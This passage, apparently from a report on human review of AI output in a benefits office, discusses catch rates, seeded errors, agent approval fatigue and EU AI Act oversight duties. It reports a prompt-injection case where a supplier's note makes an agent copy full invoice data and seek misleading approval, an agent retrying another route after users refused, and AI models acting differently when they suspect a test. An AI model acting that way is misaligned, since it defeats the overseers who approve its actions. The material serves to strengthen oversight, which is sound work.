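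Unaided work doesn't maintain a caseworker's skill if she still uses AI, for example by asking a chatbot on her phone when she is under pressure. It also fails if the claims are too few or too simple. Error rates on unaided claims then rise from year to year, or newcomers never reach the level of their older colleagues. A conversation may reveal the problem sooner. IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge* reports an order of 30 November 2026 about a lawyer who consulted his phone before almost every answer in a hearing in Illinois. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel saw no sign that he paused to assess whether the answers were accurate or served his client. She found no invented citations in his written submissions, so checking the documents alone would not have revealed his dependence on AI, which became visible only when he had to answer questions. The office can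 likewise occasionally ask a caseworker to explain a refusal with the file in front of her but without the draft.

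## Checking generated text, code and the actions of AI agents

A recommendation to grant or refuse a claim is either right or wrong, and a caseworker can test it by deciding the claim herself. A generated letter or report contains many statements, and a single wrong one can make it unusable. Suppose a draft contains 40 statements, each with an independent 98% chance of being correct. All 40 are correct in about 45% of such drafts (0.98⁴⁰). If a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong statements, about 27% of the drafts still contain an error.

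Accurate statements in a generated text make the wrong ones harder to notice. Someone who has confirmed ten sentences in a row has good reason to trust the eleventh, and a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Omissions are even harder to notice. A caseworker correcting a generated letter tends to work on the sentences in front of her, whereas she would probably come across the relevant facts in the file if she decided the claim herself.

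### A procedure for text

Lawyers have had to deal with this problem early because courts can sanction them for citations they did not check. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty* describes *Ayinde*, a 2025 English case in which some of the cited authorities did not exist and others did not support the lawyers' argument. A database search shows within a minute whether a judgment exists, but somebody has to read the relevant passage to tell whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

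A careful reviewer first splits the text into separate claims, because one sentence often contains several. "The tribunal held in 2019 that severance pay is not income and that the office must repay deductions" contains a date and two rulings, and the judgment may support only one of them. She then checks the claims in order of how much harm each would do if it were wrong. For each claim, she reads the passage in the source itself, since a summary by the same AI system may repeat the error. The passage has to support the claim as worded. Often a source is on the right subject but has "may" where the draft has "must", or applies to a different group of people.

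Finally, she looks for what is missing. This works best if, before reading the draft, she has listed the points it should cover. She also searches for later judgments that changed the law and for facts in the file that weaken the argument.

Suppose the benefits office's lawyer has a system draft a one-page submission for an appeal, with ten citations. Four of them carry the argument and six provide background. The page also states five facts about the claimant. With invented but plausible times, the check looks like this:

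| Task | Items | Minutes per item | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the page into claims and rank them | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Find and open the sources | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Read the passages behind the central citations | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Read the passages behind the background citations | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Compare the facts with the case file | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Look for missing law and facts | 1 | 10 | 10 |
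| **Total** | | | **67** |

If the lawyer needs two hours to research and write such a page herself and ten minutes to get a draft from the system, AI appears to save her 110 minutes. The check reduces that saving to 43 minutes. Replacing each central citation that turns out to be unusable takes perhaps another 20 minutes, so with three of them she loses time. A specialist who could write the page in an hour loses time even if every citation is sound.

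Confirming only that the ten sources exist takes 10 minutes and preserves most of the time saved, but it misses every real judgment that doesn't support the sentence citing it. If the lawyer has only half an hour, she would do better to read the four central sources, which takes 28 minutes, and to delete any background citation she has not checked.

### What tests and reading show about code

A reviewer can check code by running it, which isn't possible with prose. A *test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. Suppose the office has an AI system write a program that reduces a benefit as income rises. Tests can show within seconds whether the program gives the right amount for monthly incomes of 0, 1,000 and 1,900 euros. A person working through the code in her head could easily get these amounts wrong. But the tests don't cover a household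 with two earners unless somebody has written a test for one. Nobody tests every case by hand, because a form with only 20 yes-or-no questions has more than a million possible combinations of answers.

Reading the code can reveal what it does besides producing the tested result. The program may write claimants' names to a file that all staff can open, or contain a special case whose only purpose is to pass a test. It may also copy a calculation that already exists elsewhere, so that only one copy is updated when the law next changes. A reader who knows the law can also check whether the program calculates the right thing. If a model misreads a rule and writes both the program and its tests, both may contain the same error, and every test then passes. Much of the code that Zhang and Coston collected could run without a fault and still predict the wrong quantity.

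The amount of code that needs reading is growing faster than the number of people who can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, and merging makes it part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The paper attributes only part of this increase to AI. It compares developers' output before and after they took up the tools, and with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimates that AI raised output about 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026.

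The company's pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

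Despite this, the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out other downsides. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Code that works but is hard to understand may cause no reverts for years. Although the share fell, the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold because there were many more changes.

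The flat revert rates also don't show that the lost human reviews were unnecessary. AI review expanded at the same time and may have caught some of what people would have caught, and the company may have let simpler changes through without a human. To separate these explanations, the company would have had to randomly assign similar changes to human review or no human review. The results also come from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, where the researchers expected unusually large gains.

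Other evidence suggests that the remaining reviews are not getting quicker. In the company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable changes by the same developers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, although He and colleagues found no such difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people produced with AI were closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little responsibility for the code got approval faster than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller effect in 224 organisations that work on AI, where people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median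 of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it.

### Approving an agent's steps or its plan

AI agents act as well as write, so checking only at the end may be too late to prevent harm. Suppose the benefits office uses an agent that takes 40 steps on each claim. It opens documents, looks up records and calculates the amount, then sends a letter and changes a payment. The office could require a caseworker's approval for every step, for the plan before the agent starts, or only for the letter and the payment change, which are hard to undo.

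Approving every step gives the caseworker the most chances to intervene but quickly becomes unmanageable. With 100 claims a day, she and her colleagues would receive 4,000 requests, which would take about 11 hours of staff time at ten seconds each. If the agent asks for approval only before it sends a letter or changes a payment, they would receive 200 requests and could spend more than three minutes on each in the same 11 hours.

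Approving a plan takes little time and can stop an agent that has misunderstood the task. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later action. For example, a reviewer could reasonably approve a plan to notify a claimant, and the agent could then write to an address the claimant left two years ago.

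*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes combining these methods. The user sees the plan before any action with serious consequences, and the agent asks again before a step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope of the task. Low-risk steps can go ahead if the system logs them and somebody checks the result afterwards. The operator has to decide in advance which steps are irreversible, and some are easy to overlook. For example, if an agent includes a claimant's name and diagnosis in a web search, nobody can undo the disclosure. Some products reduce the number of approval requests by confining the agent to a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Codex works freely inside its sandbox and asks only when an action would cross the boundary.

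Checks at intervals can also save time on long tasks. If each of 30 steps has a 2% chance of going wrong, about 45% of runs contain an error, and a mistake in the third step may spoil the 27 that follow. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed that people who find a bad result usually read the agent's history from the beginning, locate the error, correct it and have the agent redo the rest. Their model places checkpoints to minimize the expected time this process takes. In a test with 48 participants, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model counts an error only as lost time, which is reasonable for a spreadsheet but leaves out the harm done by errors such as paying the wrong person.

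A request for approval can be misleading even when it concerns the right step. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, but the request doesn't show what is in the file.

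The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests, with 20 volunteers for each. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
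| The same details, the user's original instructions and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but after statistical adjustment its effect could be anywhere from a 19.7-percentage-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary. As in the experiments with planted errors, unsafe requests were far more common here than in normal use.

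### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to carry out an individual action. Like the Spanish police officers' 95% acceptance rate, this does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they give plans more thought, but part of the difference must also come from people disliking plans for many reasons other than danger.

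Anthropic also tested how people respond to a request they ought to refuse. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people get used to requests and start approving them without scrutiny. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

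Anthropic used these results to promote an automatic alternative to approval requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The true catch rate at work may be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to make approving each step a dependable safeguard.

People approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience with an agent. The technology news site The Decoder reports that, in another Anthropic study, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this to mean that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching and stepping in when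 something looks wrong. The interruption rate does not measure how many harmful actions users miss, and interrupting an agent does not restore a file it has already deleted.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains.

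A system that learns from past approvals may make matters worse. As *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues, someone may approve the same action repeatedly out of fatigue, so the approvals are poor evidence of what that person wants. Refusals can also be ineffective. One software practitioner interviewed for the study had refused several requests, but the agent tried another way of doing the task, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. In the benefits office, if a caseworker refuses to let the agent send a claimant's file to an outside address, the refusal needs to cover every way of sending it, including as a link or a copy.

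### AI tools that help the reviewer

An automated checker can examine every step and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier, a model that sorts commands into safe and dangerous ones, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so commands that look harmless to a classifier apparently tend to look harmless to people too. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

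The overlap can be larger when one AI model checks another's work. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors in a general test. At that rate, it would miss 80 of the office's 400 wrong drafts. But if 200 of those drafts are wrong because of a misreading of the law that the checker shares, it may miss 90% of them, or 180. It would also miss 40 of the other 200, for a total of 220. The office therefore needs to know the checker's catch rate on errors made by the office's own system, because the rate on other errors can be much higher.

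A model that checks its own draft is especially likely to repeat a mistake, as the ten identical wrong answers in the tests by Simpson and colleagues suggest. A model from another company may do better, but it may have learned the same misconception from similar texts. If a document is missing from the file, no checker working from the file will find it. The office can make shared mistakes less likely by having the checker decide the claim from the original documents before it sees the draft. Ordinary software can settle some points, such as whether the sums add up or a cited judgment exists.

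AI can also help a person check work instead of judging it. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a display that turns an agent's log into a diagram. With the diagram, 20 people experienced with coding agents took 44 seconds on average, instead of 100, to answer questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. Studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that faster checking is not always more accurate. Among people who missed an error, those using the redesigned display were more confident that the agent was right than those using the ordinary one. Participants often justified a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Among three earlier designs, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each of these studies had only 12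 participants, but the pattern makes sense because a requirement gives people something to compare the result with.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, can also undermine AI-assisted checking. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to answer four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants first guessed on their own, then questioned a language model that they knew was usually but not always right. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model's own first answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by accepting them all.

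Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, and the probabilities they gave for their final answers were somewhat less reliable. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people checked a model's long answers by searching online, and some also received the model's guidance on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

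The models in these experiments are old, and the participants were not experts in the subjects. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people using AI had outperformed both people alone and AI alone, and concluded that this was probably because the people knew things the model did not. Caseworkers have such knowledge when they have spoken to the claimant or know a local employer. When a refusal depends on a disputed fact, a checking tool could show the evidence for and against granting the claim side by side, with a link to the page for each point. The caseworker would have more to read, but she would no longer start her search with only the system's answer in mind.

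## Testing whether the review works

The benefits office can easily show that a caseworker signed every decision, but the signature doesn't show whether she compared the draft with each document or even opened the file. A form adds little, because she can tick "income verified" without looking at the payslip. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes such *ceremonial* review from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. It cites repeated warnings that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent. The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, gives a recruitment example in which a manager clicks to reject the candidates an automated process has scored lowest. It regards this as rubber-stamping and treats the rejections as fully automated.

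To find out whether its caseworkers really check, the office has to see what they do with drafts whose correct answer it knows.

### Error rate, catch rate and false correction rate

The system's own error rate should be measured first, because the other figures are hard to interpret without it. Suppose the office picks 600 of the month's 10,000 drafts at random and has experienced staff decide those claims from the original documents, without seeing the draft or the caseworker's decision. They find 24 wrong drafts, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7% to 5.9%, so the number of wrong drafts that month could be between about 270 and 590.

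The 600 drafts also went through ordinary review, so the office can check how many of the wrong ones its caseworkers corrected. If they corrected 14 of the 24 wrong drafts, the catch rate is 58%, with a confidence interval of 39% to 76%. The interval is wide because real errors are rare. To find 60 of them, the office would have to decide about 1,500 claims from scratch, which would cost 30,000 euros at the 20 euros per claim assumed earlier.

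*Seeded errors* are cheaper. These are known errors that the office places among real drafts to test whether caseworkers notice them. If it seeds 60 and caseworkers catch 36, the catch rate is 60%. The interval comes from a standard formula named after the statistician Edwin Wilson:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share (0.6), *n* is the number of seeded errors (60), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 47% to 71%. Halving its width would require roughly 240 seeded errors. If caseworkers caught 42 of 60 after a change to the software, the apparent gain of 10 percentage points could reflect a true change anywhere from a 7-point loss to a 27-point gain.

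The random sample contains 576 correct drafts, so the office can use it to estimate how often caseworkers make correct drafts wrong. If they did this to six drafts, the false correction rate is about 1%, with an interval of 0.5% to 2.3%. Over a month's 9,600 correct drafts, that means between about 45 and 215 new errors. The range for corrected errors is narrower, between 190 and 285, based on the interval for the catch rate. An office that only seeds errors can't estimate the number of new errors, which is the less certain of the two.

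### Override rate, time and agreement

The override rate is easy to measure because the software records every change. It also puts an upper limit on the catch rate, because nobody can correct a draft without changing it. If 400 of 10,000 drafts are wrong and caseworkers override only 50, they can't have caught more than 50 of the 400, or 12.5%. Even if only 270 drafts were wrong, the lower end of the interval above, the limit would be 18.5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, concludes that someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is fair over a few hundred drafts, but not over a single day's 25, because a caseworker has a 36% chance of seeing no wrong drafts that day.

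A high override rate doesn't prove that the review works either. If 400 drafts are wrong and caseworkers override 800, at least 400 of the overridden drafts were correct, and the share of wrong drafts caught could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Some changes to correct drafts may be harmless rewording, but others may have caused a family to lose its benefit. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases alongside the correction rate.

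Time per case has a similar weakness. If the median is 90 seconds, most drafts are not getting the full eight-minute check. A median of eight minutes is weaker evidence that they are, because a draft may stay open on the screen while the caseworker answers the phone.

Live supervision should be judged by how long an error continues before someone stops it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides this into the time from the system's action to an alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. Measuring only the time until review would have missed most of the delay in an incident that OpenAI disclosed. Its monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began the review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

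Agreement between reviewers shows whether they apply the same standard. Suppose two caseworkers independently check the same 200 drafts, each overrides eight, and only two of the overrides concern the same draft. They agree on 188 drafts, or 94%, which sounds excellent. But two people who each overrode 4% at random would agree on about 92%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

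Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.22, so the two caseworkers mostly object to different drafts. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, three experts judged 280 outputs without knowing which set-up had produced them and reached an average kappa of 0.67. Reviewers who agree closely can still be wrong, since they may all have learned the same misreading of a rule.

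### What airports have learned from planted images

Other fields have used seeded errors for much longer. Pistillo and colleagues mention that American clinical laboratories must process samples with known results, which are not disclosed to them, alongside those of real patients. At many airports, software inserts an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million such images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The software had added an image to 2.9% of bags.

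The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Planted images can therefore distinguish better officers from worse ones, but they overstate how much officers catch, since officers caught 79% of the covert items and a larger share of the planted ones.

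One likely reason is that planted images can look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which officers at an international airport found about a third of them unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that such flaws may undermine the method. Officers may also come to recognise the images. Their average hit rate rose to around 90% over the four years, but the data cannot show how much of the rise was due to skill rather than familiarity. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average approaches 90%. In the United Kingdom, QinetiQ, which produced *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, reviews the quality of new image collections for the authorities. The benefits office could likewise ask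 someone outside the caseworkers' team to try to tell its seeded drafts from real ones.

Seeding also raises the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people find common targets more often than rare ones, and planted errors or threats make targets more common. Airports benefit from this effect. An office that seeds for one month and then stops should expect its caseworkers to catch a somewhat smaller share of errors afterwards.

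Judging individuals fairly takes many more seeded errors than judging the whole office. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 planted images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. For scores that have consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images per officer, depending on the period. If 25 caseworkers share 60 seeded errors, each sees two or three. A caseworker who catches 60% of errors will miss both of two seeded errors 16% of the time, so the office should not reprimand her for it. Even at the airport's seeding rate, each caseworker would see about 12 a month and need more than a year to reach 159.

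### Choosing seeded errors and keeping them harmless

The mix of seeded errors can determine the result. *Counting the Bandages* seeded only wrong figures, such as numbers from an old reporting period, another company's numbers or transposed digits. The office's equivalents would be last year's benefit rate or an income figure from another claimant's payslip. Such errors are easy to produce, but omissions may be harder to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI tools search for them. The best tool found 71, and together the tools found 93. The remaining seven were all omissions. People may have different blind spots, but a test without omissions would not show whether people miss them.

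Suppose that the office's caseworkers caught 32 of 40 seeded wrong amounts and four of 20 seeded omissions, which gives the same total of 36 out of 60. If the random sample shows that half of the system's real errors are omissions, the relevant catch rate is the average of 80% and 20%, or 50%, with an interval of roughly 39% to 61%. The office should therefore base its seeded errors on the real ones found in the sample.

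A seeded error must never take effect. When an airport officer reports a planted item, the software removes it and the officer examines the real bag again. The office can keep errors out of live claims by planting them in copies of closed claims, for which it already knows the right answer. It has to block these copies from triggering a letter or a payment, whatever the caseworker signs. It also has to reveal the test before the caseworker phones the claimant about a closed claim. The office can use copies with no added error as another measure of the false correction rate.

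Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues note that officers who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that their alarm was not a test. A caseworker could make the same mistake, so she needs to know that "not a test" means she should investigate further. The office should tell staff that it plants errors in some drafts, but not which ones.

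### What a review record should hold

When somebody later discovers a wrong decision, the office needs to know whether the caseworker could have caught it. Apart from any legal duty to keep records, it therefore needs to store five things for each check:

- the draft exactly as the caseworker saw it, with the version of the system
- the documents available to her at the time, and which of them she opened
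- the time she spent on the claim
- any change she made, with the text before and after
- her reason for approving or changing the draft

A screenshot of today's file cannot replace a record of what the caseworker saw when she made the decision. If the employer's letter arrived the day after, she could not have considered it, and if an updated system now produces a correct draft, nobody can see what misled her. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, likewise recommends logging what reviewers did to challenge or override an automated decision and what they considered. The office can also audit its records for missing fields, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes, but a completed field may still be uninformative. If a caseworker gives the reason "checked against file" 300 times in a month, the field shows only that she signed off.

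The record should stay open after the sign-off. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track whether a person reviewed each output, what defects were found later, how serious they were and how long they took to find. The office would get most of this information from appeals and the monthly sample.

### How good the review has to be

A catch rate of 60% may be ample for one purpose and far too low for another. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to decide which. Their method, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), tests an AI system together with the review that an operator plans for it. The share of correct final results is

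*R* = *u* × *a* + (1 − *u*) × *h*,

where *u* is the share of outputs that go out unreviewed, *a* the share of those that are correct, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The operator uses one set of cases to find the cheapest routing rule that meets its target. It then freezes the rule and tests it on new cases. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower confidence limit for *R* reaches the target. If it fails, the operator may not adjust the rule and test it again on the same cases.

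The researchers, at Scale AI, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, using half the questions for each stage. The target was 76% correct. GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% with review of 10.9% of cases, but it failed because its lower limit was 72.5%. With so few cases under review, it could not have passed even with perfect reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5 passed with 29.6% of cases under review and GPT-5.4 with 39.2%. The two were almost equally accurate on their own, but Sonnet's confidence scores were better at picking out its errors.

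No reviewers took part, however. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct, and every result depends on that. They also report the lowest share (*h*) at which each system would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. If half of the reviewed cases were wrong before review and reviewers introduced no new errors, Sonnet's reviewers would need to catch about 35% of the errors and Luna's about 78%. Most published catch rates fall between these two, so the assumption matters a great deal for some systems and little for others. In the simulation *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the success rate of human correction had a moderate effect. The combined method brought 24 jurisdictions below the error threshold at a 60% success rate and 27 at 100%.

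The benefits office can calculate its own minimum catch rate. Suppose it has people check only the least certain 2,000 drafts and wants at most 300 wrong decisions a month. The unchecked drafts contain 120 errors and caseworkers spoil about 17 correct drafts, so they may miss at most 163 of the 280 errors they see, which requires a catch rate of at least 42%. The simple result of 36 out of 60 meets that minimum, since its lower limit is 47%. After adjusting for omissions, the interval starts at 39%, so the true catch rate could be above or below the minimum, and the office needs more seeded omissions before it can decide.

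### When to redesign, retrain, narrow or withdraw

The pattern of missed errors shows what to change. If nearly all caseworkers miss the same seeded errors, the cause is probably the screen, the time allowed or the evidence they can see, and the office should redesign the review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests also measuring how many seeded faults reviewers catch unaided. If a caseworker notices that a child has been left out when she works from the file alone, but not when she has the draft in front of her, she knows the rules and needs a different procedure. If she misses it both times, she needs training. Low agreement may mean that the rule is unclear.

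If the misses cluster in one kind of claim, such as those from self-employed people, the office can have caseworkers decide those claims themselves and keep the system for the rest. It should withdraw the system altogether if redesign and training don't bring the review up to the minimum, or if checked drafts are wrong more often than decisions made without AI. With a catch rate of 60% and a false correction rate of 1%, the error rate after review exceeds the 6% assumed for caseworkers on their own once about 13% of drafts are wrong.

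The office should write down these limits before it sees any results, while nobody has a reason to explain a bad one away. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends tying withdrawal to concrete failure thresholds. Repeated tests will sometimes fail by chance. If the true catch rate is exactly at the minimum, a 95% interval will fall entirely below it in about 2.5% of months, giving a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A bad month should therefore trigger a larger test immediately, and withdrawal only if that test confirms the result. For errors that could leave a family without any income, the office may prefer to stop first and test afterwards. A new version of the system, a new form or a new kind of claim also calls for a new test.

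### Calls to make such tests compulsory

Several proposals from 2026 would require organisations to demonstrate the quality of their review. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human oversight as a control that itself needs validation, including its timing and the ways it fails. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research want the US government to develop a reporting standard for leading AI companies. Companies would report what share of seeded flaws gets past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers, and how often people override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. Outsiders have already tested some of the monitors this way, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

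Automated monitors and human reviewers need separate detection rates. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50. Reviewers could catch every flaw they see while almost all of the flaws planted to test the review never reach them. Pistillo and colleagues also expect such tests to overstate real detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

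An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, went further and called for compulsory randomised trials of human oversight as part of the assessment that high-risk systems undergo before release. If people could not prevent a system's biases, the article argued, nobody should use the system in that form. A randomised trial would show whether people make better decisions with the system than without it, which seeding cannot. Such a trial could rule out systems that nobody can oversee, but the developer would run it before release, with reviewers who have time and know they are in a trial. The benefits office would still have to test its own caseworkers during a backlog.

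## What the law requires of the human check

Two EU laws apply to the benefits office's check. The AI Act treats the system as a product and requires that people be able to oversee it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects claimants against certain decisions in which no person took a real part. An office can comply with the AI Act and still breach the GDPR. Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that the check must catch.

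### What the developer must build in

Article 14 of the AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, including those public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. According to *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect the classification. The office's system therefore stays in this category even if a caseworker signs the decision.

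The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the provision as it stood after the amendments of July 2026. The developer must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The developer builds some of them in, such as a link from each statement in a draft to the page it comes from. It may also specify measures for the operator to carry out, such as a second reading of every refusal. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

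- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt

The last item may mean a stop button on an industrial robot. For the benefits office, it could mean a way to suspend all drafts at once when someone discovers the system is using last year's rates.

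The overseer can only understand the system's limits if the developer knows them, and a developer that builds on another company's language model may not. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with a bank in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The company that turns a general model into a recruitment system is responsible for meeting the Act's requirements, but it depends on the model's supplier for much of the technical information. The employer who uses the system will also lack any information the supplier withholds.

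None of the five abilities requires anyone to approve each output. Article 14 requires that a person *can* override a draft, which is compatible with routing, live supervision or later audits. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera in a crowd to a watch list. The operator may not act on such a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks are important because a second person who sees that a colleague has confirmed the match has a reason to agree.

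The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A mistaken match can be especially harmful in these areas, so the exception removes much of the rule's value. Under Article 26, police who use a system to identify someone from earlier recordings still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on that person based solely on the system's output.

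### What the operator must do, and from when

The operator's main duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the consolidated law, shows that the July amendments did not change the wording of this duty. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists further duties. The operator must follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A public authority may not use a system that should be registered in the EU's database of high-risk systems but is missing from it.

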